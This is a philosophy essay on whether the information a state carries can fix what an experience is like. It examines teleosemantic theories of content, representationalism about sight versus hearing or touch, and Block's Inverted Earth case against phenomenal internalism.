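Perception can mislead, even though information in Dretske's sense can't be false. Someone who presses on a closed eye may see light where there is none. Her ganglion cells are firing, but this time their firing doesn't carry the information that light has arrived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes Dretske's later theory, which allows for such errors. In that theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can have that function without performing it, just as a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any. On the usual account, the gland has this function because natural selection preserved earlier pineal glands for secreting melatonin.

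Nobody has to assign a function of this kind. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes the aim of such theories, called teleosemantics, as showing how a physical agent's internal states could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact". Machines are different because their functions come from the people who design or use them. If the processor's function is to find edges in images, after the swap it carries information about sound but misrepresents every click as an edge. The explanation of that error includes the engineers who gave the processor its function, while a false flash caused by a finger on the eyelid can be explained without anyone in that role.

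Dretske focuses on what a signal has the job of indicating, while the philosopher Ruth Millikan puts more weight on how other systems use it. On her theory, a representation stands between a producer and a consumer that evolved or learned to cooperate. For example, a honeybee dances, and other bees fly off to find nectar. The length and direction of one part of the dance vary with the distance and direction of the nectar, so a rule maps each dance to a place. For Millikan, the right rule is the one that explains how the ancestors of today's consumers found food. This is an external mapping of the kind premise 2 describes, but no one chose it. Bees used it long before any biologist worked it out, and a biologist who used a different rule would get the nectar's location wrong.

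However, Millikan's theory may not give the objector what he needs. Many animals turn their heads towards a flash or a noise. Suppose a single motor mechanism turns the head in response to signals from either the retina or the cochlea. Turning helped the animal's ancestors only when something worth facing lay in that direction, whichever organ the signal came from. So the two signals have the same content, and nothing in that content is visual or auditory. Their contents differ only where the animal uses the signals differently, perhaps to pick fruit by its colour or to answer a call by its pitch.

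The philosopher Karen Neander ties the content of a sensory state to what the sensory system evolved to respond to. If natural selection favoured visual systems partly because they went into a certain state in response to red things, that state represents red, even when something else causes it. The system also responds to the light that red things reflect. Neander excludes this light from the content on the grounds that selection favoured the response to it because it was a means of responding to red things, and not the other way round.

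Neander's theory distinguishes the retina from the cochlea by what their states are about. A cochlea isn't sensitive to colour, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to colour, and the same is true of a retina and pitch. One system's states can therefore be about red and the other's about middle C without an observer having to interpret them that way. But where both systems respond to the same thing, such as the position of a snapping twig, part of their content will be the same.

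If this kind of content depends on history, a perfect replica of a person that came together by accident, which philosophers call Swampman, would have none. Some writers avoid this conclusion by defining functions without reference to selection. The philosopher Bence Nanay, for instance, ties a trait's function to what would contribute to the organism's fitness. Functions defined this way are also independent of observers, because whether seeing a cliff edge would help an animal survive doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

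### What the frog's signal means

The main difficulty for all these theories is that the natural facts may not determine a single content. When something small, dark and moving crosses a frog's field of view, its visual system produces a signal and the frog darts out its tongue. The signal could mean "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". The choice affects what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the signal means "fly", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

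The philosopher Jerry Fodor imagined a case in which every fly around the frog, and nothing else there, was small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would then have been equally good for frogs, so we could describe the detector's function either way. Fodor argued that if content depends on which description we choose, teleosemantics hasn't explained content by natural facts. He wasn't arguing that information needs an observer, but his argument is some of the best support for premise 3.

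The problem would remain even if the match were less close. Responding to small dark things helped frogs catch them, catching them fed the frogs, and feeding helped the frogs survive. Selection favoured the detector because of this whole sequence, so each step is arguably part of the detector's function.

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga divides the problem into two questions, using the example of neurons that fire when a small target moves across a dragonfly's eye. The first is where along the causal chain the neurons' content lies, for example at the mosquito or at the pattern of light on the retina. The second is which of the mosquito's properties they represent, since it is black, small and nutritious as well as being a mosquito. Artiga thinks Millikan's theory answers the first question, because the dragonfly's motor system needed a mosquito in a certain place to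 get food, and a pattern of light was not enough. But in Artiga's view the theory leaves the second question open, because the mosquito's size and nutritional value both help explain why the catch succeeded.

Millikan herself holds that the frog's signal means there is food. Neander objected that an infected fly, or a crow standing nearby, would also have kept the frog from benefiting, so the signal ought to mean something like "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of signalling such a complicated condition only if what reached the eye carried information about it, which it did not.

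Paul Pietroski's story about imaginary creatures called kimu is more awkward for Millikan. A mutation gives some colour-blind kimu a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. Every morning they climb a hill to see something red, which happens to keep them away from the predators in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no predators here, even though a kimu would walk up to a red flag in the middle of a pack of them. She accepts this result. The case shows again that the content may include little that we would call visual, since a mutation that made the kimu climb towards a pleasant sound would have produced a state with the same meaning.

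Neander answers that the frog's signal means that something small, dark and moving is present. The visual system can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. On this account, the frog would be right even about a pellet, but it can still make errors. Frogs with damage to a brain area called the thalamus lunge at an experimenter's hand or at their own legs, and those responses count as errors.

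We can extend Fodor's example to sight and hearing by supposing that every fly near the frog buzzes and nothing else does. The signal might then mean "small, dark, moving thing" or "buzzing thing", so its content could be visual or auditory. Neander's theory still selects "small, dark, moving thing", because the frog's eye isn't sensitive to the buzz. The objector therefore has good reason to prefer her theory, at least for simple sensory states.

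Other philosophers, including Karl Bergman, accept that the frog's signal has no single content. Bergman compares this indeterminacy to vagueness. There may be no fact about whether a man with a few hundred hairs is bald, but a man with none is bald whatever anyone says. Similarly, there could be no fact about whether the signal is about flies or food, even though it is definitely not about the temperature of the water.

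Some philosophers are more critical of these theories. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* recounts a conversation with three philosophers who took it as accepted wisdom at Rutgers University that nobody had properly solved this family of problems. The post's author thought the theories had made important progress. If the three are right, we lack a theory of how nature fixes content, but that doesn't show that observers fix it.

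### Meaning something to the system

Putnam's later criticism of causal theories of reference, including his own, gives a more direct argument for premise 3. As Müller (2009) explains in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, uses of the word "gold" are causally related to many things besides the metal, such as jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks. Putnam argued that singling out the metal requires a speaker's desire to refer to it. Even choosing one cause as the relevant one reflects what we want to explain.

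Putnam's argument is persuasive for words, which speakers introduce for their own purposes, but less so for a ganglion cell. The cell needs oxygen to fire, but oxygen is present whether or not an edge is in view, so it doesn't explain why the cell started firing just now. Natural selection further narrows the candidates for what the firing represents. Putnam could reply that we chose to look at selection. But we also chose to study digestion, which occurred before anyone studied it, so choosing to study a process doesn't make the process depend on us.

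The robot reply proposes giving the Chinese room a camera, and Searle's answer concerns what the man inside understands. Müller (2005), in *There Must Be Encapsulated Nonconceptual Content in Vision*, agrees with Searle that the man would not even know that some of his input came from a camera. A computer would understand even less, since the man at least understands the English instructions. Müller contrasts what an outside observer can take the symbols to mean with what they mean to the system itself. But information in Dretske's sense needs no interpreter, inside or outside. In one of his examples, light from a distant star carries information about what the star is made of, and did so before there were astronomers. So even if the robot understands nothing, the content of its symbols need not depend on an observer.

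Searle also says, as Bishop and Nasuto report, that the robot reply tacitly concedes that cognition involves more than manipulating symbols. This concession is a problem for anyone who thinks the program alone is enough, but not for the objector, who can hold that what the symbols are about depends partly on what they are connected to.

A system can also use information without understanding it in Searle's sense. In *Visual Concepts*, Matthen notes that the acoustic patterns of "bat" and "bottom" have no opening segment in common, yet English speakers hear both words begin with the consonant b. On his explanation, the speech-recognition system identifies how the speaker moved her mouth. A bird in the room receives the same sound and the same information but doesn't hear a b. The content depends on what kind of animal is listening, so it is relative to a perceiver, but not to an observer who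 interprets the perceiver's brain. A defender might call the listener an observer of her own states, but on Matthen's account the sorting happens before she has any experience to interpret.

Lerchner argues that robots lose their connection to the world when a converter turns the sensor's voltage into digital states. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that the conversion both creates and breaks the connection between the computation and the world at the same moment.

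The conversion does lose some detail. If a converter divides a range of 5 volts into 256 steps, each step is about 0.02 volts wide, and the program can't distinguish two voltages within the same step. But a reading of 200 still depends on the voltage being in one narrow band, and the voltage depends on how bright the scene is. By the xerox principle, the reading therefore carries information about that brightness.

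Animals' sense organs also convert their input. Aydede and Güzeldere (2005), in *Cognitive Architecture, Concepts, and Introspection*, describe transducers that turn the energy reaching the sense organs into forms that perceptual systems can use. The retina turns light into chemical changes and then into nerve pulses, and the cochlea turns vibrations into pulses. If conversion alone broke the connection to the world, people would be cut off from it too. Lerchner could object that someone calibrated the camera's converter, but that objection doesn't extend to animals, because nobody calibrated the retina.

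In any case, his main conclusion, as Bishop and Nasuto present it, is that it is a mistake to suppose that manipulating converted symbols could produce a subject who has experiences. He may well be right, but the symbols could be about light even if the machine has no experience of it.

Bishop and Nasuto also think that robots have nothing at stake. An organism has to keep itself alive, and its hunger, pain and drives give its situation a significance that no engineer assigned. They contrast this with a "zombie mouse", which flees predators and looks for food as a real mouse does but has no inner life. They also describe a robot, built by Nasuto and colleagues, that ran on living rat neurons grown on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's environment and sent back motor commands, but the system showed no evidence of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto take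 this to show that living tissue isn't enough without the metabolism of a whole organism. That lack of evidence only weakly supports such a broad claim. Even if they are right, the neurons' firing may still have carried information about the robot's surroundings.

More importantly, their requirement seems to count against premise 3. If a hawk's shadow matters to a mouse because of what hawks do to mice, it matters whether or not a biologist is interpreting the mouse's brain. This is close to Millikan's view that content depends on how signals have helped organisms to survive. So Bishop and Nasuto have described how the states of any animal with something at stake can have significance without an observer. They haven't described a difference between sight and hearing, though, since the mouse has just as much at stake when it hears the hawk.

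A defender of the reply could restrict premise 3 to machines, whose functions come from people. But the objector's best examples are brains. If the content of a brain state doesn't depend on an observer, the defender needs the strongest form of premise 4, that what an experience is like depends on nothing outside the subject.

### Networks and their training

Premise 3 may be too broad even for machines, because training an artificial neural network resembles selection in some ways. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network called SmartCredit that gives a loan applicant a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. A diagram of the network's roughly 150,000 connections doesn't help, but its history is more informative. During training, the network scored millions of old cases, and the program adjusted the connections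 to bring those scores closer to the ones human assessors had given. With different data, the same starting network could have learned to predict people's political affiliations or favourite films. Cappelen and Dever argue that we should explain the content of such a system's states by external facts like these, and that existing theories that do this are too closely modelled on human beings.

The meaning of 550 depends on people in a way that the meaning of the frog's signal doesn't, because people chose the data and the goal. But it depends on what they did during training, not on how anyone reads the number today. Similarly, breeders decided which dogs to mate, but a pointer that freezes at the scent of a bird is still responding to the bird. If the bank began to treat 550 as a measure of taste in films, it would predict applicants' taste badly. The frog's problem also arises here. Since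 the training rewarded agreement with human assessors, 550 might mean that the applicant is a poor risk, or only that an assessor would have given her a low score.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière make a related case for language models, which learn mainly from text. They argue that training can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world, particularly when developers adjust the model according to people's preferences among its answers, and that the model needs neither a camera nor a body for this. If that is right, a network that has only processed text could have states that are about red, and the content of those states would not depend on whoever reads its output. But being about red would not be enough to make a state visual, since a written description of a sunset is also about red.

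## Theories that derive experience from content, and how they separate sight from hearing

Representationalists derive what an experience is like from what it represents. Their theories are the most developed form of the objection that visual information makes for visual experience. Nobody thinks that a page describing a sunset has an experience of red, so representationalists have to say what an experience has that the page lacks. They disagree about what an experience needs besides content, and in particular about whether it matters which sense represents that content.

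### No difference in character without a difference in content

Representationalists claim that phenomenal character supervenes on content, meaning that if two experiences have the same content, they have the same phenomenal character. *Tracking representationalism* (Bourget and Mendelovici, 2013) gives an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Someone is looking at a red pen. If we change what her experience is like, say by switching the pen for a blue one, we also change what her experience represents.

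Supervenience alone doesn't explain anything. Two rooms can't differ in Celsius temperature without differing in Fahrenheit temperature, but neither reading explains the other. The philosophers Terry Horgan and John Tienson hold that the most basic kind of content exists because of what experiences are like, whereas the objector needs content to explain experience. Many representationalists therefore make a stronger claim, that having an experience with a certain character simply is representing a certain content, perhaps in a certain way.

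The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three strengths of representationalism. Weak representationalism is the claim only that sensory states always have content, which leaves room for qualities that content doesn't account for. Strong representationalism is the claim that representing something in the right way is enough for a sensory quality such as red, and that the right way can be described in functional or other familiar physical terms. Pure representationalism is the claim that content is enough by itself. According to the encyclopedia, nobody holds the pure view, because representation alone is easy to produce and found everywhere. For example, a person can represent red by writing "rouge" on a blackboard or by tapping out Morse code.

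Bourget and Mendelovici, however, have each defended a pure version. They suggest that conscious and nonconscious states might differ in content, perhaps because nonconscious contents are less determinate. Bourget (2017), in *Representationalism and sensory modalities*, also mentions the condition that an experience not derive its content from anything else. This would exclude Morse code, whose dots and dashes get their content from people. But the condition concerns how a state gets its content, so it seems to add something beyond the content itself.

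The view is attractive partly because it places sensory qualities in what an experience represents rather than in the brain state that represents it. Suppose a red flashbulb goes off and a man sees a green after-image, though nothing in the room or in his brain is green. Representationalists compare his experience to a false belief. It represents a green patch at a certain spot in the room where there is no such patch, just as a child can believe that Santa Claus is jolly even though there is no Santa Claus. So they don't have to suppose that the man is aware of something green that isn't physical. The theory also suits the objector, who began from the fact that the pulses in the optic and auditory nerves are much alike, because if it is right, there was never any reason to look for blue or middle C in the pulses.

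Pautz (2020), in *Representationalism About Consciousness*, makes a related argument about shape. We can't completely describe what it is like to see a blue ball without mentioning roundness, but we can completely describe the accompanying brain activity by saying only which neurons fire, when, in what direction and how intensely. Pautz concludes that the experience is something more than the brain activity, even if the activity is enough to produce it. David Papineau replies that experiences essentially involve only neural properties, and so denies that a complete description of the experience has to mention roundness. Pautz's premise seems more plausible than Papineau's denial of it. The argument gives us reason to think that seeing a ball involves representing roundness, but someone could accept that and still doubt that content fully determines what seeing the ball is like.

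### Transparency and its counterexamples

The best-known argument for representationalism is called the argument from transparency, because it says that we look straight through our experiences to the things they present. It comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who in 1990 asked his readers to look at a tree and attend to the intrinsic features of their experience. He predicted that they would find only features of the tree, including how it looks from where they are. Michael Tye developed the argument and extended it to bodily sensations. Someone who attends to her experience of a trumpet likewise notices loudness and pitch, which seem to belong to the sound. Tye adds that changing the colour a tomato appears to have also changes what the experience is like. He thinks the best explanation is that phenomenal character is a kind of content.

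But failing to find a feature is a sign that it is absent only if we would have found it had it been there. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument must also assume that introspection could detect any further mental feature of the experience that mattered, and that it never does. Amy Kind and Brian Loar reply that, with some effort, people can become aware of features of the experiences themselves. Ned Block calls such features mental paint. A gallery visitor can look at the unicorn in a painting or at the brushstrokes, and Block thinks introspection can do something similar.

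Blurred vision is often offered as a counterexample to the supervenience claim. When a short-sighted man takes off his glasses, his experience of a ball changes, but it doesn't look to him as if the ball has changed. So the character of his experience seems to differ while the content stays the same. Dretske replied that a blurred experience represents its object as fuzzy, while Tye replied that it leaves the object's exact outline unspecified. Tye's reply is more convincing, since the man doesn't take the ball to be fuzzy. Bourget and Mendelovici also argue that a blurred experience always leaves out some detail about the world. If so, its content differs from that of a sharp experience, and the example doesn't refute the supervenience claim.

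Pautz gives a more general reply. Anyone who notices a difference between two experiences is aware of some apparent difference in properties, and representationalists can always say that the experiences represent those properties. This makes the theory very hard to refute but also less informative. If every felt difference counts as a difference in content only because someone felt it, we can't use content to explain the feeling. Pautz admits that this reply may not always be plausible, such as when someone shifts her attention without moving her eyes.

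Pain and mood are harder for these theories to explain. On Tye's view, a stabbing pain represents sudden damage at a definite place in the body, an ache represents internal damage at a vaguer place, and both represent the damage as bad. The body can plausibly detect damage, but damage alone seems to leave out how pain feels. Representing the damage as bad comes closer to the feeling, though it isn't clear that the body can detect badness. Free-floating anxiety doesn't seem to be about anything. Tye first suggested that moods represent departures from the body's normal balance, and later that some represent the world in general as having an emotional quality. Kind objects that neither suggestion captures what moods are like.

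Moods may matter even to an objector who cares only about sight and hearing. In *A link between global and intermodal intentionalism*, Speaks (2009) argues that two claims may be either both true or both false: that content settles phenomenal character for all experiences, and that it does so across different senses. If content settles character for every type of state, the natural explanation is that the nature of content can explain the nature of character. We would then expect content to settle character whichever sense was involved. If moods are an exception, that explanation is in doubt, and the objector has less reason to think that content separates sight from hearing.

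Sight and hearing also provide a counterexample. Someone who perceives a vase falling can tell by introspection whether she sees it or hears it. If seeing it and hearing it don't differ in what they represent, she is introspecting something other than content.

### What Tye and Dretske add to content

Bourget and Mendelovici describe four states that all represent the same pure red. A person might see the color, think about it, or have a belief about it that isn't currently on her mind, or an early stage of her visual processing might represent it without her awareness. Only the first state feels like seeing red, and the last two don't feel like anything. If all four have the same content, then content alone isn't enough for experience.

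Tye deals with these cases by requiring poised, abstract, nonconceptual, intentional content, or PANIC for short. A state is intentional if it is about something. Its content is poised if it is ready to affect beliefs and desires, and abstract if no particular object is part of it. Pautz notes that two people looking at different but identical-looking balls can have exactly the same experience, so which ball they see makes no difference to what the experience is like.

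Content is nonconceptual if a person can be in a state with it without having the concepts we would use to describe that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* mentions evidence that people can tell apart more shades of colour than they can remember or have concepts of. So a person can see an exact shade of red without having a concept of that shade. Bourget and Mendelovici complain that Tye never says precisely what makes a representation nonconceptual, though he suggests it may depend on whether the representation lets us recognise the same property on another occasion.

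Thinking about red and believing something about red both use the concept of red, so on Tye's account neither is an experience of red. The early visual state isn't an experience either, because it isn't available to belief. A photograph of a red door passes part of the test, because it captures an exact shade that may have no name and carries far more detail than the sentence "the door is red". But nothing in the photograph is poised to affect a belief. When someone looks at the photograph and forms a belief about the door, her own visual state is poised, and the experience is hers.

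Dretske's conditions are similar, but he states them in terms of evolved functions, which he thinks give sensory states their content. The auditory system, for example, has the function of providing information about the pitch, intensity, timbre and direction of sounds, and it does this by entering different states for different values of each. For Dretske, an experience is a state whose content comes from an evolved function of this kind and which also has the function of supplying information to the systems that handle concepts.

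Both philosophers need a condition of this second kind because indication is common. Pautz imagines an early single-celled organism with states that indicate light and dark. We don't think it was conscious of light, and on Tye's theory it wasn't, because it had no beliefs for those states to influence. Consciousness, on this theory, began only with creatures that could think. Pautz points out that the theory will then be circular unless it has an account of thought that doesn't rely on consciousness. Whether the theory counts a machine as conscious depends on that account too. The processor that stores 190 when a dark patch meets a bright one is in much the same position as the photograph. If we connected it to a program that used the 190 to steer a robot, Tye would have to say whether the program had beliefs before he could say whether the 190 was poised.

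The conditions may also be too easy to meet. Some people with damage to the visual cortex deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, but can guess with surprising accuracy what is there. Block has used this condition, called blindsight, to argue that a state can be poised and nonconceptual without being conscious. Tye could answer that the state isn't really poised, since the patient forms no belief until someone asks her to guess. This is a reasonable answer for blindsight as we know it, but if a patient learned to prompt herself, it seems possible that she would form beliefs readily and still see nothing there.

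The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats unconscious perception differently, by separating a sensory quality from what it is like to be aware of it. A daydreaming driver who brakes at a red light saw the light and its redness, although she was unaware of it. On this view, her state had the quality red, but there was nothing it was like for her to be in it. Representing red in the visual way explains the quality, but awareness needs a separate explanation.

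### The seen and the felt square

A woman looks at a square tile, then closes her eyes and runs a finger around its edge. Both experiences represent something square, but seeing the tile is unlike feeling it. If the two experiences have the same content, then experiences can differ in character without differing in content, and the supervenience claim is false. Block gives a similar example in which one person sees something fall from above and another hears it.

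To assess such cases, we need to know what makes an experience visual. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished four ways of sorting experiences by sense: by their usual stimulus (such as light), the properties they represent (such as colour), what they are like, and the organs and mechanisms that produce them. If we define a visual experience as one that represents colours, it is trivially true that visual content makes an experience visual. Bourget sorts experiences by what they are like, and the objector must do the same for his claim to explain anything.

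Dretske and Tye answer that the total contents differ. When the woman looks at the tile, her experience also represents its colour and its distance from her. When she touches it, her experience also represents its texture and perhaps its coldness. Someone who sees a vase fall represents its colour, while someone who hears it fall represents the pitch and loudness of a sound. The experiences therefore differ in content as well as in character, so they are not counterexamples to the supervenience claim. The answer is most convincing for deep blue and middle C, the objector's favourite examples, because no one hears a colour or sees a pitch in ordinary perception.

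It is less convincing for what the two experiences share. The supervenience claim allows any difference in content, however small, to go with any difference in character, however large. But if content explains character, we would expect the part about squareness to contribute the same thing to both experiences. Bourget is committed to this, because he holds that anyone who experiences a complex content also experiences each of its parts. The woman therefore has one experience of squareness when she sees the tile and another when she feels it, and on his theory these must be exactly alike. Block says he has imagined subtracting the extra contents and found that the remaining experiences still differ. Bourget says he can't do this. Their disagreement is hard to settle, since few people can be confident about what it would be like to see a shape with no colour or brightness.

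A representationalist could instead deny that sight and touch represent the same property. In the seventeenth century, William Molyneux asked John Locke whether someone born blind who knew a cube by touch would recognise it by sight on first being able to see. If she wouldn't, one explanation is that sight and touch represent different shape properties. But she might also fail because she had not yet learned to connect two ways of representing the same property. The claim that the properties differ is also hard to reconcile with the view that states represent what they indicate, because the tile has only one shape for sight and touch to indicate.

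William Lycan, a strong representationalist like Tye and Dretske, gives a different answer. He thinks that sight and touch represent things in different ways, and that the way of representing affects what the experience is like. Content therefore determines what an experience is like only among experiences in the same sense. We can think of each sense as a function from contents to characters. If S is the content that something is square, vision(S) and touch(S) can differ. This explains how seeing the tile and feeling it can be as different as they seem, without requiring a hidden difference in content.

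But it also gives up the main part of the objection. On Lycan's view, the difference between seeing red and seeing green may still be a difference in content, but the difference between seeing the tile and feeling it comes from the sense rather than the content. The objector wanted to explain why an experience is visual by the kind of information it carries, and Lycan explains it partly by how the system carries the information. Lycan thinks these ways of representing are functional roles, but he doesn't say which roles. Without that detail, saying that an experience feels visual because it represents visually doesn't explain much. O'Dea (2006), in *Representationalism, Supervenience, and the Cross-Modal Problem*, raises a related worry, that the supervenience claim ends up "apparently ungrounded".

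Bourget argues against Lycan's answer by considering experiences that involve more than one sense. Suppose a dog barks at you. You see the dog and hear the bark, and you also experience the dog as producing the bark. We can write the content as

∃x∃y (Dog(x) ∧ Bark(y) ∧ Produces(x, y)),

which says that there is a dog, that there is a bark, and that the one produces the other. Three separate experiences of a dog, a bark and production wouldn't be enough, because they would leave open whether the dog produced the bark or the bark produced the dog. You must therefore experience the content as a whole.

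Suppose you see a dog and hear it bark. If every experience represents its content in some way, Bourget asks in what way this one does. You don't represent all of it visually, since you don't see the bark, and you don't represent all of it by hearing. If you represent it in some neutral way, this doesn't explain why the experience includes seeing a dog, because on Lycan's view you might have perceived the same dog shape by hearing, as in echolocation. The remaining option is a composite way of representing, in which you represent the dog visually and the bark by hearing. But this description already mentions the dog and the bark, so the supposed way of representing repeats much of the content. If there were also a silent dog that you could only smell, the description would have to say which dog you see and which you smell. Bourget's own view avoids this problem, because it holds that a content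 is visual to the extent that it includes colours and auditory to the extent that it includes sounds, and a single experience can include both.

This is a good argument against treating a sense as a setting that applies to a whole experience at once, but it may not defeat every version of Lycan's answer. Lycan could say that ways of representing belong first to the parts of an experience, which the brain then relates to one another. The visual state that represents the dog would remain visual when the brain linked it to the state that represents the bark. Bourget would ask how the brain represents the link. That is a fair question about how the brain combines information from different senses, but every theory has to answer it.

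A third answer is that a system's function determines which sense its states belong to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a visual representation of red must come from a normal human visual system or something that functions like one. On Dretske's account of function, the woman's first experience would be visual because it occurs in a system that evolved to provide information about colour and light, and her second would be tactile because it occurs in one with a different function. An advantage of this answer is that evolved functions don't depend on an observer.

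However, this answer seems to reduce to one of the other two. A system's function might matter because it determines what the system's states represent. The seen and felt tile then differ in character only if their contents differ, as Dretske and Tye say. Or the function might matter even when the contents are exactly the same. Then something besides content affects the character, as Lycan says, namely a fact about the system's evolution or its causal role. Knowing that a state occurs in the visual system identifies which sense it belongs to, but doesn't explain why it should feel different from a state in another system with the same content.

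So an objector who wants content alone to distinguish the senses should side with Dretske, Tye and Bourget. He must then either accept that what it is like to see a square has something in common with what it is like to feel one, or find a difference between the shapes the two experiences represent.

### Which experience occurs, and why any occurs

On the theories of Tye and Dretske, an experience is a state that represents some content in a certain manner. The manner is the same for all experiences and consists of conditions such as being poised and nonconceptual. Photographs, beliefs and early visual processing don't meet all of these conditions, so they aren't experiences. Among states that do, the content determines which experience each one is, such as seeing blue or hearing middle C.

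Bourget says his theory is meant to explain why experiences have the particular characters they have, but not consciousness in general. Pautz takes representationalism to be the claim that having an experience is identical with a person's standing in a relation, R, to certain properties. R must make it possible to think about those properties, and a person can stand in R to properties that nothing around her has, as in a hallucination. Pautz says this describes the structure of experience and isn't meant to explain it. Tye and Dretske give one answer to the further question of what makes some creatures stand in R to anything.

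The critics of computational functionalism are therefore right that carrying visual information doesn't make the photograph or the little processor conscious, and the leading representationalists agree. Chalmers's argument about zombies, creatures that are physically and functionally like us but have no experiences, counts against the conditions in M as much as against any other physical account of consciousness. If we can coherently conceive of a creature that meets all of Tye's conditions but has no experiences, and if what we can conceive is a guide to what is possible, then the conditions don't guarantee experience. But this is no objection to the claim that content determines which experiences a conscious creature has, which is all the objector needs and the most he can get from representationalism.

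It is harder to say whether content makes the selection intelligible. Bourget and Mendelovici raise what they call the mismatch problem. When someone sees red, her visual system plausibly tracks a surface's disposition to reflect light of around 650 nanometres. This disposition seems no better suited to the way red looks than to the way green looks or a pain feels. Likewise, a vibration at 262 hertz, the frequency of middle C, seems no better suited to being heard than to being seen. Representationalists can reply that the colour we see and the disposition physics describes are one property, and that they seem to be two only because seeing and physics give us such different ways of thinking about it. Bourget and Mendelovici doubt that this reply works. If they are right, the objector can tell us that states about light go with visual experiences and states about sound with auditory ones,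 but not why it isn't the other way round.

A reliable rule for predicting experiences would still be worth having. Bourget and Mendelovici distinguish the question of what consciousness is from the problem of predicting which experiences accompany which physical states. They think that, on any theory that comes close to solving the second problem, an experience has the content that its vehicle tracks in the outside world. That is probably too strong, since integrated information theory includes a rule of this kind that doesn't involve tracking. But their suggestion lets the objector answer the question about an unfamiliar animal. The objector can find out which properties the animal's sensory states have the function of indicating, and predict that its experiences, if it has any, will differ from ours where those properties differ.

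The rule also implies that the two identical copies of the processor, one connected to a camera and the other to a microphone, have different experiences if both have experiences. Some representationalists, including Horgan and Chalmers, avoid this result by appealing to a kind of content that internal duplicates must share. Since the two copies would share this content, it can't make one of them see and the other hear. To keep his explanation for such cases, the objector must hold that what an experience is like can depend on something outside the subject.

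## Whether what an experience is like can depend on things outside the subject

An objector who says that the copy of the processor with a camera sees, while the copy with a microphone hears, has to reject premise 4, the claim that a subject's phenomenal character does not depend on anything outside the subject. If premise 4 is true, the reply can succeed without premise 3, and so needs no claim about observers.

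### The reply without observers

On the theories of Dretske, Millikan and Neander, the content of a mental state depends on something outside the subject, but not on what anyone thinks about that state. Whether a burn is a sunburn depends on something outside the skin in a similar way. If a lamp damages one woman's skin in exactly the way the sun damages her sister's, both have burns, but only the sister has a sunburn, because only her burn was caused by the sun.

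A defender of the reply can accept one of these theories and still argue that content cannot ground phenomenal character, because what a subject's states are about depends on things outside the subject, while what its experience is like does not. If content did ground phenomenal character, subjects who were alike inside could have different experiences. So it doesn't help the objector to show that nature fixes content without observers. It may even help the defender, because these theories explain how nature does this by tying content to an animal's surroundings or its past, which supports the premise that content depends on things outside the subject.

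Pautz, in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, makes the second premise more precise. Roughly, a property is intrinsic if having it does not constitutively depend on contingent things wholly distinct from the individual that has it. A lamp can cause a burn without being part of what having a burn consists in, and a tomato can likewise cause an experience without being part of what the experience consists in. Phenomenal internalism is the view that two subjects who share all their intrinsic properties must have exactly the same kind of experiences. Phenomenal externalism denies this.

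Philosophers call a feature of the mind narrow if what is inside the subject fixes it, and wide if it depends partly on what is outside. Vojtovic (2010), in *A Critical Approach to Representationalism from a Largely Sellarsian Perspective*, uses these terms to sort positions. Dretske and Tye hold that content and character are both wide. Horgan and Chalmers hold that character is narrow and accept a kind of content that is narrow too. The defender needs content to be wide and character to be narrow. Two thought experiments are meant to show both.

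### Inverted Earth

On Inverted Earth, everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart here, so the sky is yellow and the grass is red. The inhabitants' colour words are also swapped, so they call their yellow sky "blue". Pautz and Stoljar, in *Introduction*, quote a story by Block in which scientists drug someone, put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes and change the colour of her body. They then take her to Inverted Earth to replace her counterpart there. When she wakes and looks up, the lenses turn the yellow light from the sky into blue light. Her retinas and brain respond as they did at home, and she notices no difference.

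At first she is wrong about the sky, because her brain state, S, still represents blue. But S now occurs regularly when she looks at yellow things, and her neighbours use "blue" to mean yellow. Block argues that her states would eventually have the same contents as the natives' states, so S would represent yellow. He concludes that the sky would still look the same to her, since her brain responds to it as it always did. The table also includes a lemon she saw before she left, which put her brain in a different state, T.

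| What she looks at | Its colour | Her brain state | What the state represents | How it looks to her, on Block's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky on Earth | Blue | S | Blue | Blue |
| Lemon on Earth | Yellow | T | Yellow | Yellow |
| Sky on Inverted Earth, first day | Yellow | S | Blue | Blue |
| Sky on Inverted Earth, years later | Yellow | S | Yellow | Blue |

Between the first day and the later years, the content changes while the character stays the same. *inverted earth* (2009) explains that this is primarily an argument against converse intentionalism, the claim that experiences with the same character must have the same content. A representationalist could give up that claim. But the case may also count against representationalism itself. Her experience of the lemon on Earth represented yellow, and the lemon looked yellow. Years later, her experience of the sky also represents yellow,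 but the sky looks blue. If Block is right, the two experiences have the same content but different characters, which representationalists say is impossible.

However, the last entry in the table depends on an assumption. Pautz and Stoljar quote Block as saying that we can assume that the brain fixes such qualities, and can stipulate in the story that the brain is the same. This is premise 4, with the brain as the subject. If it were the only reason to think that the sky still looks blue, Inverted Earth would illustrate the premise without supporting it.

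Bartlett offers another reason in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*. Harman devised Inverted Earth in 1982 to support the opposite conclusion, judging that the sky would look orange to someone who had fully adapted. He modelled it on Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid people call "water" has a different chemical make-up. Many philosophers accept that a traveller who stayed there long enough would come to think about the new liquid without noticing any change, but few accept that someone could fail to notice the sky turning from blue to yellow. Bartlett concludes that externalists who think the sky's appearance would change need a positive reason for this, and he finds none.

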